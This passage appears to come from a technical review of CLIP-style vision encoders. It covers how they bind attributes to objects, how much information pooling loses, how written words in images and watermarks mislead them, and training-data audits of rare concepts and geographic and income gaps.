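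If both encoders record the binding but in different directions, a linear map should be able to align them. Koishigarina and colleagues kept CLIP frozen and trained a matrix $A$ so that the score $v^\top A\,t$ favours correct captions over swapped ones. On test scenes, this raised the accuracy of caption choice from 0.50–0.58 to 0.94–0.97. It also raised the cosine similarity between the weights of the image probes and the text probes from 0.09–0.20 to 0.65–0.78.

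When the training scenes left out some coloured objects, such as brown cubes, the map scored 1.29%. A version trained on ordinary photographs lowered CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard classification test, from 0.56 to 0.46. It raised accuracy on SugarCrepe's swapped captions from 0.62 to 0.74, but a model without access to the images does about as well on those captions.

Training the map on colours and objects didn't help with spatial relations. Accuracy stayed at 0.31 on What's Up, where guessing among four captions would score 0.25. It rose to 0.54 when Koishigarina and colleagues trained the map on half of the spatial data and tested it on the other half. The features therefore contained some recoverable spatial information, but each kind of concept seems to need its own training.

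Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, offer an explanation for both the success of the probes and the failure on new coloured objects. They found that CLIP's vector for a scene is roughly a sum of one vector per object. On PUG:SPARE, such sums explained up to 84% of the variance in the image vectors. Sums of separate colour and animal vectors, which contain no binding, explained up to 71%. The binding is therefore in a fairly small remainder, which a probe can isolate but cosine similarity mixes with the rest of the vector. When Uselis and colleagues subtracted the separate colour and animal vectors, the probes' accuracy fell from 94% to 5% on single properties but was still 85% on whole objects.

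They then trained small neural networks to predict CLIP's vector from a description of the scene. For combinations of properties that were not in the training data, the predicted image vectors mostly gave the right individual properties but gave the right objects at most 20% of the time. CLIP seems to have learned many coloured objects one by one, without a simple rule for building new ones. Other models they trained from scratch did learn such a rule. In the largest experiment, with 125,000 possible objects, accuracy on unseen objects went from below chance to nearly perfect when the share of objects used in training rose from 30% to 40%. This is further evidence that training matters more than any geometric limit, although all the scenes were synthetic.

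### Crowded scenes and pooling

CLIP's image encoder computes a vector for each patch of the picture and then pools the information from all the patches into one vector. As with the toy encoders that add up vectors, an average over patches can keep the associations between attributes and nouns if, for example, red cubes have a distinctive vector of their own. *No Hard Negatives Required* argues that pooling completely destroys these associations, which is too strong. The probes on two-object scenes contradict this claim, and so do the paper's own results. Fine-tuning a SigLIP model with its pooling step unchanged raised accuracy on swapped attributes from 71.5% to 78.8%.

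Frozen features lose much more information when scenes are crowded. In CLEVR scenes with up to ten objects, the accuracy of Koishigarina and colleagues' image probes fell from about 0.9 to about 0.6. Part of this decline comes from stricter scoring, because a scene with three cubes counted as correct only if the probe got every cube's colour right.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measured the loss in bits. Let $O$ be the list of coloured shapes in a scene, $F$ the list of colours and shapes regardless of how they combine, and $Z$ the features. The information about objects is

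$$I(O;Z)=H(O)-H(O\mid Z)\;\ge\;H(O)-\mathcal{L},$$

where $H$ is entropy and $\mathcal{L}$ is the probe's expected loss on new scenes. The inequality holds because no probe can have a lower loss than the uncertainty that really remains. Subtracting what the features reveal about $F$ leaves the binding alone. Each scene had 18 objects, and the encoder was DINOv2, which learns from images without captions.

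| Features | Probe | Share of object information recovered | Share recovered beyond single colours and shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One summary vector | Linear | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| One summary vector | Quadratic | 44.9% | 37.9% |
| One summary vector | Deep network | 48.5% | 42.4% |
| All patch vectors | Attention with quadratic readout | 92.2% | 94.1% |

The patches contained nearly all of the binding information, the summary vector contained perhaps half, and a linear probe could read almost none of that half. The figures for the summary vector are lower bounds, since a better probe might find more. But the deep network had about 46 times as many parameters as the quadratic probe and did only slightly better, so the summary vector probably lacks much of the information.

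CLIP's features are no worse than DINOv2's at capturing binding. On somewhat different scenes with seven colours and seven shapes, probes recovered 47.7% of the binding from CLIP's features and 41.8% from DINOv2's. For colours in real photographs, the figures were 45.8% and 41.8%, so synthetic scenes may matter less than crowding. Lowering the camera in CLEVR scenes, so that objects overlapped more, also reduced the share recovered from DINOv2's features, from 58.7% to 45.0%.

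The number of objects is not the whole explanation. Koishigarina and colleagues trained linear classifiers to detect one red sphere among green spheres and red cubes, and accuracy stayed above 0.80 with up to 35 objects, while text matching was at chance. Here the classifier had to recognise only one combination, and the scene had only two other kinds of object. In principle, features that recorded exact amounts of each colour and shape without binding them could also pass this test, because red objects outnumber cubes only when the red sphere is present. This seems unlikely because CLIP counts so badly.

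Comparisons between encoders can also depend on the probe. In *SpaRRTa* (2026), a test of spatial relations, DINOv2 did better than VGGT, a model trained on three-dimensional geometry, when a linear probe read only the summary vector, but VGGT did better when the probe could use all the patches. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) found that quadratic probes were much better than linear ones at telling whether two patches belong to the same object. A poor result from one linear probe is therefore weak evidence that an encoder lacks a concept.

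### Images that CLIP embeds almost identically

In *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024), Tong, Liu and colleagues searched two large image collections for pairs of images that CLIP embeds close together (cosine similarity above 0.95) but DINOv2 embeds further apart (below 0.6). They wrote 300 simple questions about 150 of these pairs, such as whether a dog faces left or right, and people answered 95.7% correctly. The differences between paired images fell into nine groups, including orientation, number, viewpoint and written text. Larger CLIP models and more training data clearly improved results in only two groups, colour and state. For orientation, none of the ten models tested got more than 26.7% of the pairs right, compared with 25% for guessing.

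Each group in that last test had only 15 pairs, so one pair changes the score by almost 7 points. Tong and colleagues also selected pairs that CLIP embeds similarly, so the results do not show how common such pairs are. The results are good evidence, though, that the main differences between CLIP's vectors often have little to do with features people notice at once.

A probe may be able to separate two images even when their feature vectors are very similar. A cosine of 0.95, for example, still leaves an angle of about 18 degrees between the vectors. Errors are unavoidable, whatever the classifier, only when the features are identical or noise hides the difference.

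Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, tested this by comparing CLIP with LLaVA-1.5, which reads the patch vectors of the same frozen CLIP encoder. On the questions by Tong and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 got 36.0% of the pairs right and CLIP got 14.0%. On one left-or-right part of What's Up, LLaVA-1.5 scored 93.2% and CLIP 1.9%. So the encoder still held the information before pooling, though LLaVA-1.5 missed most of the pairs from Tong and colleagues.

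Li, Koh and Du then trained a version of LLaVA-1.5 that received only CLIP's summary vector. It answered 8.7% of the left-or-right pairs correctly, compared with 68.9% for a similarly trained version that received all the patches. This suggests that pooling removes the difference between left and right, or at least makes it very hard to recover.

In another experiment, more relevant to listing candidate concepts, they converted LLaVA-1.5 into an encoder that produces one vector per image, and gave it a question along with the picture. It matched 95.1% of the left-or-right pairs correctly with the question and none without it. A single vector can therefore hold the relation if the encoder is given a question about it, but then someone has to name the candidate concept before the encoder processes the image.

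### Left and right, absent or unreadable

*Discarded or Unreachable?* (2026) tests whether ten encoders discard information or keep it in a form that text matching cannot use. In one experiment, linear probes identified which of two objects was on the left with an accuracy of 0.771 to 0.990, using the part of the pooled vector that reverses when the picture is mirrored. The vectors therefore contained the left-right relation, but text matching performed at chance for all ten encoders.

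A second experiment, with more tightly controlled pictures, gave a different result. Probes of the pooled vectors could tell almost perfectly whether two objects were side by side or one above the other. But for nine of the ten encoders, no probe, linear or nonlinear, did much better than chance at identifying which object was on which side. Probes of the patch vectors from the same pictures identified all four arrangements with an accuracy of 0.811 to 0.986. The encoder had therefore computed the relation, but as far as anyone could measure, it was absent from the pooled vector. Taken together, the two experiments show that the same concept can be unreadable in one set of pictures and absent in another.

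Captions have a similar problem. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) scores how well text vectors preserve spatial relations. The vectors of the words expressing the relation scored 0.930, close to the maximum of 0.938, but the final vector of the whole caption scored only 0.070, well below the 0.372 for an unordered bag of words. This may be one reason why the linear map of Koishigarina and colleagues reached only 0.54 on What's Up even with spatial training, since no map can restore information that the caption's vector has lost. Single sentences did much better than full captions when the vectors of all their words were averaged, so short candidate phrases may lose less information.

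### One concept with several directions

A probe can also find a direction that works for only one kind of picture. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, studied 46 image encoders and ten changes, such as from two to three, clean to dirty or young to old. For number, they used dots, raised fingers, handwritten digits and rendered objects. Within each kind, they matched every picture of "two" with a similar picture of "three" and averaged the differences between the paired vectors. They checked whether this average direction also fitted other pairs better than random ones.

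Within each kind of picture, every encoder had a direction in its features from two to three. Across kinds, that direction carried over in only 46.9% of tests. It failed in 8 of 12 cases for one encoder trained on class labels. It carried over in all 12 for a CLIP model, but the agreement was weak, with an average cosine between 0.08 and 0.29 across kinds, compared with 0.51 to 0.74 within them. Directions for concepts with a more constant appearance carried over more often. The direction from dog to horse did so in 99.3% of tests, whether the pictures were photographs or sketches.

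The features still contain each direction, so information is not lost here in the way it is with pooling. But a high probe score on one kind of picture is poor evidence that the encoder has a general concept. If the labelled pictures all show hands, a classifier head may learn "three raised fingers" and fail on three dots. Even within one kind of picture, the direction may track something that changes along with number, such as the area the dots cover.

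### What a probe needs and a search lacks

Training a probe for tanks requires pictures of tanks in dark weather and empty forests in bright weather, labeled by whether they contain a tank. But those labels would already remove the ambiguity from the task. A probe can therefore confirm that the features contain a concept only if someone has already thought of that concept. Huang and colleagues note that their method needs a predefined vocabulary of features, and that a model may not use the information a probe finds.

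A probe's success is also weaker evidence about pretraining than it seems. Uselis and colleagues trained probes on an image encoder with random weights, and the probes identified objects 71% of the time, compared with 96% for probes on CLIP. An untrained network scrambles the information in an image but doesn't erase it, and a probe trained with enough labels can recover some of it.

A search without such labels is difficult because too many directions fit. In a space with 768 dimensions, a linear head can produce every possible labelling of 769 images, unless their vectors line up in special ways. With 300 labelled and 400 unlabelled images, some head therefore fits all the labels and gives the intended answer on every unlabelled image. But other heads fit the labels equally well and give each of the other $2^{400}-1$ patterns of answers, so the existence of the right head is no evidence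 that a search will find it. Training usually favours strong signals, and in CLIP the binding accounts for much less of the variance than single colours and objects do.

Even so, heads that disagree have an advantage over text matching. Suppose every positive example shows a red cube beside a green sphere, and every negative example shows a blue cube beside a green sphere. The label could mean "something is red" or "the cube is red". CLIP scores for these two phrases would probably not separate the meanings, because a blue cube beside a red sphere also contains red and a cube. The probes of Koishigarina and colleagues suggest that a linear head could learn either meaning in scenes this simple. If training produced one head for each meaning, the two heads would disagree about the blue cube and red sphere, and a person could choose between them by labelling that one picture.

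In a scene with 18 objects, a linear head on the summary vector would probably fail, so the search would need more flexible heads or the patch vectors. CLIP would also name the heads poorly, because "red" might be the closest phrase to both heads.

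## Experiments with written words in images

A photograph of a horse and a picture of the printed word "horse" look very different, but CLIP's image encoder represents both as similar to the phrase "horse". The two concepts are entangled because either one raises the phrase's score, and the score doesn't show whether the image contains a horse or the word.

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) looked for the pictures that most strongly activate individual neurons in CLIP's image encoder. One neuron responded to spiders, to Spider-Man in costume and to the written word "spider". Another responded to smiles and to words like "joy", so Armstrong's photographs of smiling faces with "happy" written on them would be a hard case for CLIP. According to OpenAI, a third responded to piggy banks and to the string "$$$".

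Goh and colleagues put wrong labels on everyday objects. In the best-known example, CLIP classified an apple with a paper label reading "iPod" as an iPod. They also printed a word eight times over each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. "Trash" changed the classification to "waste container" for 95.4% of the photographs, and "meow" changed it to "Siamese cat" for 46.5%. The researchers had searched for words that worked well, so these rates are not typical. The classifier was a linear probe on CLIP's features, so the confusion also affects classifier heads trained on ordinary photographs.

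Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, measured the overlap between CLIP's representations of written words and of the things they name, without using the text encoder. They rendered the name of each ImageNet class as text on a white background and matched each photograph to the closest of these pictures. This gave the right class for 10.6% of the photographs, about a hundred times the rate expected from guessing. With the text encoder and a simple phrase for each class, CLIP got 56.7% right, so the overlap is only partial. CLIP could also match pictures of random letter strings to their spelling, with 61.8% accuracy among 20,000 strings, so some of its reading ability must not depend on a word's meaning.

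### Captions that repeat the text in the picture

The likely cause is the training data. Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, ran text-recognition software on almost two billion pictures in LAION-2B, a public collection of captioned web images. They found text in 54.6% of the pictures. In 33.4% of all pictures, at least one word of the caption also appeared in the image. Of all caption words, 15.4% appeared in the picture exactly as written, or 30.5% when Lin and colleagues allowed for small recognition errors. (Their introduction also says that over 90% of captions share a word with the picture, but their own counts give 61%, even among pictures that contain text.)

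Such captions give CLIP a shortcut in training. If a book cover and its caption both contain the title, CLIP can match them by reading the title, without recognising anything else in the picture.

Lin and colleagues tested how much the text in pictures matters by removing it and filling in the gaps. This lowered the average similarity between picture and caption from 0.336 to 0.297. Filling in similar areas, at positions taken from other pictures, lowered the average only to 0.326, so most of the drop came from losing the text.

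They also trained small models from scratch on three million image-caption pairs each. A model trained on pictures containing text that shared no words with their captions reached 19.3% accuracy on ImageNet, close to the 20.4% reached by a model trained on a random sample of pairs. When every caption word also appeared in the picture, accuracy was 1.2%. This is the best evidence on the cause because it separates the effect of text in pictures from the effect of captions that repeat that text.

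Training data selection can make the problem worse. LAION-2B includes only image-caption pairs that OpenAI's CLIP scored above a threshold, and pairs tend to score high when the image contains words from the caption. In Conceptual 12M, which was selected without CLIP, only 6.2% of caption words appeared in the images.

### Photographs with handwritten labels

In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) tested how often models pick a word written in a real photograph instead of the object shown. Nine people photographed objects next to a sticky note with an unrelated word on it, such as a clock beside the word "taxi". The 1,162 photographs contain 660 different objects and 206 words. For comparison, the researchers painted over the writing but left the note in place. Each model had to choose between the object and the word, so guessing would get 50% right.

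| Model | Writing covered | Writing visible |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP (ViT-L, 336 pixels) | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| CLIP-type model trained on LAION-2B (ViT-B/16) | 98.7% | 69.2% |
| SigLIP (ViT-B/16) | 99.2% | 81.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7 billion parameters | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion parameters | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.4% | 84.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

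Across 99 dual encoders, the handwritten word lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on average. Larger notes had a stronger effect, and larger encoders were no more robust than smaller ones. Digitally added words lowered accuracy by 36 points, which makes them a somewhat harsher test than handwriting, though still a convenient substitute.

The comparison of training data supports Lin and colleagues' account. An encoder trained on an unfiltered web collection got 88.7% right with the writing visible, while one of the same design, trained on the part of that collection that OpenAI's CLIP scored highest, got 71.2%. Filtering also changes the size and content of the data in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of repeated captions.

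The two studies seem to disagree about which encoders are most biased towards text. Lin and colleagues concluded that a model trained on LAION-2B was more biased than OpenAI's CLIP, because it gave a higher similarity between a picture of a word and the word itself (0.368 against 0.317). Westerhoff and colleagues found that OpenAI's models were clearly the most easily misled. But similarities from different models aren't on a common scale, and an encoder can read a word well without the word overriding the object in the image. The SCAM result is more relevant to choosing between candidate concepts.

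All the LLaVA models in the table use the OpenAI encoder from the first row, but they receive its patch vectors. The largest still got 84.9% right, so the patches must contain enough information about the object. The language model's size seems to matter a lot, because the versions with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters scored only about 58%. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 are no longer current, but *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, August 2026) still found enough errors in four generative models to test a defence against misleading text.

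### Attempts to separate the word from the object

Materzyńska and colleagues trained a matrix that projects CLIP's 512-dimensional embeddings into a smaller space. The training pulled together pairs that shared an object, such as a photograph with and without a printed word, and pushed apart pairs that shared only a word. A penalty kept the matrix close to orthogonal to preserve most of CLIP's structure. On 180 photographs of objects with handwritten labels, the projection raised accuracy from 49.4% to 77.2%.

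The reverse projection was trained to keep the word and discard the object. With only 64 dimensions, it raised accuracy at matching pictures of real words to their spelling from 76.3% to 91.9%, while accuracy on ImageNet objects fell to 0.2%. So a large part of the information used to read words lies in a small, separate subspace.

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, looked for this signal inside the encoder. They printed wrong class names on pictures and trained linear probes on the summary vector after each layer. Information about the object built up gradually across the layers, but information about the word appeared abruptly in the second half. At the last layer, probes identified the word more than 99% of the time.

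The word reaches the summary vector through attention heads, components that each combine information from different patches. For each head, Hufe and colleagues calculated the share of its attention that fell on patches with text,

$$T=\sum_{x}\frac{\sum_{t\in \mathrm{text}(x)}A_t(x)}{\sum_t A_t(x)},$$

where $A_t(x)$ is the attention from the summary vector to patch $t$ of picture $x$. Starting with the highest $T$, they stopped heads from writing to the summary vector if this improved accuracy on pictures with misleading words. They ended the search before accuracy on ordinary pictures had dropped by a full percentage point. In the smallest model, this meant switching off 8 of 144 heads.

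For comparison, they also used text-recognition software to find the words, then blurred them. The next table gives accuracy before and after each repair. The last two rows use the same large encoder, while the projection was applied to a smaller model and tested on different pictures.

| Repair | Objects, with a misleading word | Objects, ordinary pictures | Reading words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | 33.0% → 40.6% | 56.7% → 50.4% | 76.3% → 1.4% |
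| Switching off heads | 51.9% → 72.2% | 79.8% → 79.5% | 65.8% → 35.5% |
| Blurring the text | 51.9% → 75.1% | 79.8% → 79.5% | Not tested |

Materzyńska and colleagues' projection lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures by 6 points, although they describe the separation as clean. Switching off heads barely lowers it. On one dataset, a printed word reduced a skin-lesion classifier's accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and switching off heads brought it back to 81.4%. Blurring was more accurate than switching off heads for every model size in the ImageNet test, but it requires running text recognition on each new picture.

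Lin and colleagues tried to prevent the problem by training a new CLIP model on 107 million image-caption pairs whose images had no detectable text. Its similarity scores between pictures of words and the words themselves were about half those of OpenAI's CLIP. Its ImageNet accuracy was 52.6%, compared with 63.3% for OpenAI's model, but OpenAI used almost four times as many pairs, so it's unclear how much of the gap came from removing text.

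Switching off a head's contribution to the summary vector may not help multimodal language models, which mostly use the patches. So Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, set the whole output of such heads to zero. They found the heads without labelled pictures, by sampling random directions in each head's output and checking which depended mainly on the patches with text. Zeroing the heads improved several multimodal language models' answers to questions about pictures with misleading words. The method by Lu and colleagues needs access only to the model's answers, not its internal components. It replaces the relevant text with two unrelated texts and checks whether the answers agree. Its recovery rate was 67.9% to 75.0%, and its harm rate was 0.5% to 1.1%.

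### Labels that follow a watermark

Watermarks misled image classifiers before CLIP. According to *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020), about a fifth of the horse pictures in PASCAL VOC, an older image collection, have a watermark in the lower left corner. One classifier had learned to recognise horses by it. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) describes exposing this by removing the watermark from a picture of a horse and adding it to a picture of a sports car, which the classifier then labelled as a horse. *Mark My Words* (2023) reports that Chinese watermarks affect many ImageNet classes in all the networks it covers.

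Frozen CLIP features make it easy for a classifier to learn shortcuts based on text in images. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) traced the similarity between two pictures back to the regions that produced it. For two pictures of garbage trucks, CLIP's similarity score came largely from a text logo in the corner, whereas two encoders trained without captions relied on the trucks. A linear classifier trained on CLIP's features distinguished eight kinds of truck with 85.0% accuracy, which fell to 80.5% when the researchers added the logo to every picture.

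A medical version of CLIP had the same problem with chest X-rays. A classifier on its features seemed to detect COVID-19 with 88.6% accuracy, averaged over the two classes. But the scans came from two sources, and all the COVID-19 scans came from the same one. Among scans from that source, 40% of patients without COVID-19 got a positive result. The similarity between positive scans came from written annotations.

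Written words can mislead even encoders trained without captions, since a watermark is also a visual pattern. *SwordBench* (2026) describes classifiers trained on pictures stamped with the name of their class, then tested on pictures stamped with the name of another class. It selects object-word pairs that sharply lower accuracy, and covers DINOv2, which was trained without captions, as well as CLIP and SigLIP.

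Suppose every positive picture shows a horse with the word "horse" printed in a corner, and no negative picture contains a horse or the word. The labelers intended the label to mean the word. In a simple model of the entanglement, the animal adds $a$ to the score of the phrase "horse" and the printed word adds $b$.

| Picture | Label if it means the animal | Label if it means the word | Score for "horse" |
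|---|---|---|---|
| Horse with the word | Yes | Yes | $a+b$ |
| Neither | No | No | $0$ |
| Horse without the word | Yes | No | $a$ |
| Word without a horse | No | Yes | $b$ |

Text matching would rank "horse" first, with a score that separates the labelled pictures perfectly, and a reader would take this to mean the animal. SpLiCE, which describes a picture with as few phrases as possible, would be unlikely to add "printed word", because "horse" already accounts for most of both signals. An unrelated watermark, such as a photographer's name, would leave more of the embedding unexplained, so SpLiCE would be more likely to add a phrase like "watermark".

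A language model could name both the horse and the printed word "horse" as candidates, but BC-LLM's prompt forbids questions whose answers would nearly always match those for a concept already on the list. On these labelled pictures, "Is there a horse?" and "Is the word 'horse' printed on the picture?" have identical answers, so once the list contains the animal, the rule excludes the printed word.

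The last two kinds of picture in the table, a horse without the word and the word without a horse, would expose the problem. If only the horse gets a yes, the label means the animal, and if only the word does, it means the word. If both get a yes, a horse or the word is enough for the label to apply, and if neither does, the label requires both. It's worth using both pictures because either one alone would leave two of these four meanings possible.

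A person has to supply these answers, because CLIP's score for "horse" is positive for both pictures. In 66% of the SCAM photographs, OpenAI's large CLIP model scored the word above the object, so $b$ may often be greater than $a$. Running a trained classifier on the two pictures also helps, but it shows what the classifier learned, which may differ from what the labels meant.

Such pictures are easy to make, since text-recognition software can find and blur the word, and a few lines of code can print it on unrelated photographs. Blurring an area of the same size elsewhere in the picture, much as Lin and colleagues did, tests whether the edit itself changes a classifier's answer. Printing a different word in the same corner tests whether a label means "horse" or any text at all.

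The repairs that make CLIP more robust could make its list of possible label meanings worse. If the label means the printed word, a repaired encoder may barely represent that concept, whereas the original represented it but mixed it with the object. It would be better to keep both projections by Materzyńska and colleagues and train one classifier head on each. One head would rely mostly on the animal and the other mostly on the word, so they should disagree on unlabelled pictures that contain only one of the two, and a person could label those. GPT-4o's 96.8% on SCAM shows that it can identify the object in a picture despite a written word, but not that it would list the word as a possible meaning of a label.

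## Audits of training data and of performance across countries and groups

CLIP can learn what a night snake looks like only if its training data includes pictures of night snakes with captions that name them. Counting such pictures for each concept is therefore an easy way to predict which concepts a proposer will miss.

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets in large collections of captioned images. A picture counted if its caption contained the concept's name and an image-tagging model also found the concept in the picture. They then compared the counts with the accuracy of ten CLIP models at text matching. Averaged over concepts of similar frequency $f$, accuracy followed a simple trend,

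$$\text{accuracy}\approx\alpha+\beta\log_{10}f,$$

so every tenfold increase in pictures added about the same number of percentage points. If going from 100 to 1,000 pictures adds five points, the next five points take another 9,000 pictures and the five after that another 90,000. The trend remained when Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million training pictures most similar to the test pictures. It also appeared in models trained only on synthetic images and captions.

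Over two-thirds of the concepts are at the low end of this curve, where frequencies are almost negligible, and the collections tend to lack the same ones. Concept frequencies correlated at 0.63 to 0.97 between pairs of collections, although the collections differ greatly in size and in how their makers chose the pictures. This is another reason to expect little from pooling the lists of two encoders trained on web data. On the 290 rarest concepts, which include eggnog and the tropical kingbird, 40 CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower than on ImageNet. The gap was smaller for larger models.

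In *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models*, Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2024) counted mentions of each concept only in captions, but included synonyms. One language model listed other names for each concept, and another discarded captions that used a name in a different sense, such as "tiger shark" for "tiger". They report that CLIP averages up to 80% accuracy on ImageNet but scores below 10% on more than ten ImageNet classes, including the night snake. Deliberately balancing the training data has a limited effect. MetaCLIP, Meta's version of CLIP, limited each of 500,000 search phrases to 20,000 pictures, but over half of the phrases had fewer than 50, including "poke bonnet", a traditional hat.

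An encoder can also score low on a concept it represents well enough if the test uses a less common name for it. "ATM" is ten times as common in the captions as "cash machine", and using it instead clearly improved accuracy on the same pictures.

In *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found only a weak correlation between an ImageNet class's frequency and CLIP's accuracy on it, which seems to contradict the frequency trend. The correlation weakened further as the training data grew. Their explanation is that each training batch contains only some of the concepts, so a rare concept doesn't always compete with the common ones. When they trained an ordinary classifier on a random subset of classes at each step, its bias towards common classes also fell.

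Both results can be right, because Udandarao and colleagues averaged over many concepts before fitting their line. Suppose the correlation between log frequency and accuracy is only 0.3 for individual concepts. If the rest of the variation is independent, averages over groups of 100 concepts with similar frequencies have a correlation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3^2}{0.3^2+(1-0.3^2)/100}}\approx 0.95.$$

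Frequency can therefore predict a model's average accuracy on rare concepts very well but its accuracy on any one of them poorly. Frequency counts are useful for deciding which kinds of concept to test, but they are a poor substitute for testing them.

Later work applies the same idea to combinations of concepts. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) uses the frequencies of single objects to predict how well CLIP retrieves pictures of objects that never appeared together in training. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) measures how much more often two concepts $a$ and $b$ occur together than they would by chance, as $\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$. Accuracy was much lower for pairs with low values of this measure, in CLIP and in generative models built on it. So a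 common object in an unusual setting, such as a stove on an earth floor, may be as hard for CLIP as a rare object.

### Where the captioned pictures come from

Things people see every day in one country can be rare on the English-language web. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) studied captions from three widely used collections for 20 things that exist almost everywhere, such as kitchens, roads and wedding dresses. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to find place names in the captions and match them to countries. On 5,000 captions they had labelled by hand, this method had a precision of 0.91 and a recall of 0.93.

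The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48.0% of the English captions that named a place. African countries accounted for 3.8% and South American countries for 1.8%. A country's share rose with the size of its economy (rank correlation 0.82). In Spanish captions, South America's share was 26.4%, so selecting captions by language accounts for much of its shortage in the English ones.

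These shares leave out captions that name no place, which made up 55.1% of the English part of LAION and 83.0% of its captions about kitchens. Few people would caption an ordinary kitchen in Ohio "American kitchen", so the true imbalance could be larger. More pictures of a country don't guarantee more variety. Norway appeared more often than Mexico, but its pictures were less diverse, and many showed mountains and bridges.

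Basu and colleagues also had to check whether each picture showed the thing in its caption. Text matching with CLIP did this badly, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.69. A classifier trained on CLIP's image features, with about 500 labelled pictures for each thing, reached 0.88. Even for an ordinary word like "kitchen", CLIP's image features may therefore contain information that matching pictures to the phrase doesn't use.

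### Household objects and landmarks

Dollar Street is a collection of 38,479 photographs of household items from 63 countries, each tagged with the household's monthly income. GeoDE has 61,940 photographs of 40 common object types from six world regions. In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) used both to test the effect of keeping only pictures with English captions, as the developers of the original CLIP did. They trained SigLIP models on 10 billion image-caption pairs, using either only pairs with English captions or pairs from the whole world with non-English captions translated into English.

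Chuang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MetaCLIP 2*, trained CLIP on captions in their original languages. They compiled lists of concepts in over 300 languages from Wikipedia and WordNet, a dictionary database, and kept the pictures whose captions matched an entry. They set a separate limit on common entries in each language so that rare entries made up about 6% of matches in every language. About 44% of the resulting picture-caption pairs were in English. The worldwide model trained on 2.3 times as many pairs as the English-only model, so it trained on as much English.

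| Test | Pouget and colleagues: English only → worldwide | MetaCLIP 2: English only → worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Household objects (Dollar Street) | 48.5% → 50.0% | 37.2% → 37.9% |
| Common objects (GeoDE) | 91.8% → 92.8% | 93.4% → 93.4% |
| Landmarks in 84 countries | 43.8% → 49.5% | 52.8% → 69.0% |
| ImageNet | 70.4% → 68.2% | 80.4% → 81.3% |

(The Dollar Street scores differ so much between the two studies that only comparisons within a column make sense.)

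Worldwide data helped most with landmarks. A SigLIP model trained only on English captions mistook the Milad Tower in Tehran for the CN Tower in Toronto, and São Paulo's cathedral for a basilica in Montreal. A proposer that lacks the intended concept is also likely to return a familiar lookalike, which can fit the labelled pictures well. The extra training pairs were not the main reason for MetaCLIP 2's gain, because a worldwide model trained on the same number of pairs as the English-only model already reached 65.8%.

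Training on worldwide data barely improved the recognition of household objects. In the study by Pouget and colleagues, the English-only model correctly classified 29.9% of pictures from households with incomes up to $200 a month, and 62.4% from those in the highest income group. Worldwide data reduced this gap from 32.5 points to 27.4. One possible explanation is that local captions give a landmark its own name, while a charcoal stove and a gas range are both called a "stove". If most pictures captioned with that word show gas ranges, the model will represent the word as close to gas ranges, and adding some pictures of charcoal stoves may not move it much. Pictures from poorer homes may also be harder to classify because they are darker or more cluttered.

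The gap appears in the image encoder as well as the text encoder. Pouget and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the country of a GeoDE picture from 25 examples per country. Accuracy was 23.2% with features from the English-only model and 36.5% with features from the worldwide model with translated captions. Heads trained on the English-only features would therefore also have less regional information. Later fine-tuning on worldwide data did not fully make up for English-only pretraining. The reverse order worked better. A model pretrained on worldwide data and then briefly trained on English data did better on landmarks than the English-only model, with no loss on ImageNet.

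In MetaCLIP 2, training on worldwide data lowered a smaller model's ImageNet accuracy from 79.5% to 78.8% but raised a larger model's. The larger model also correctly answered 57.4% of multiple-choice questions in local languages about pictures, compared with 49.0% for SigLIP 2, whose training data are 90% English.

In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025), Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues increased the number of different image-text pairs from 10 billion to 100 billion without increasing the amount of training. The error rate for guessing the country of a Dollar Street picture fell from 59.1% to 53.7%, but for naming the object it fell only from 48.6% to 47.4%. As with MetaCLIP 2, more data helps an encoder learn what different places look like, but does much less to connect an ordinary word with all the things it can refer to. Wang and colleagues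 also found that keeping only pairs that CLIP scores highly reduces cultural diversity, even at this scale. LAION's makers used the same kind of filter.

### Photographs by blind people

Rare concepts also occur within rich, English-speaking countries. *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users* (Massiceti, Longden and colleagues, 2023) tested 25 versions of CLIP on photographs and videos taken by people who are blind or have low vision. Accuracy was on average 15 percentage points lower than on ordinary web pictures, and no version closed the gap. Blur, bad lighting and unusual camera angles caused part of the gap, but the objects pictured also contributed.

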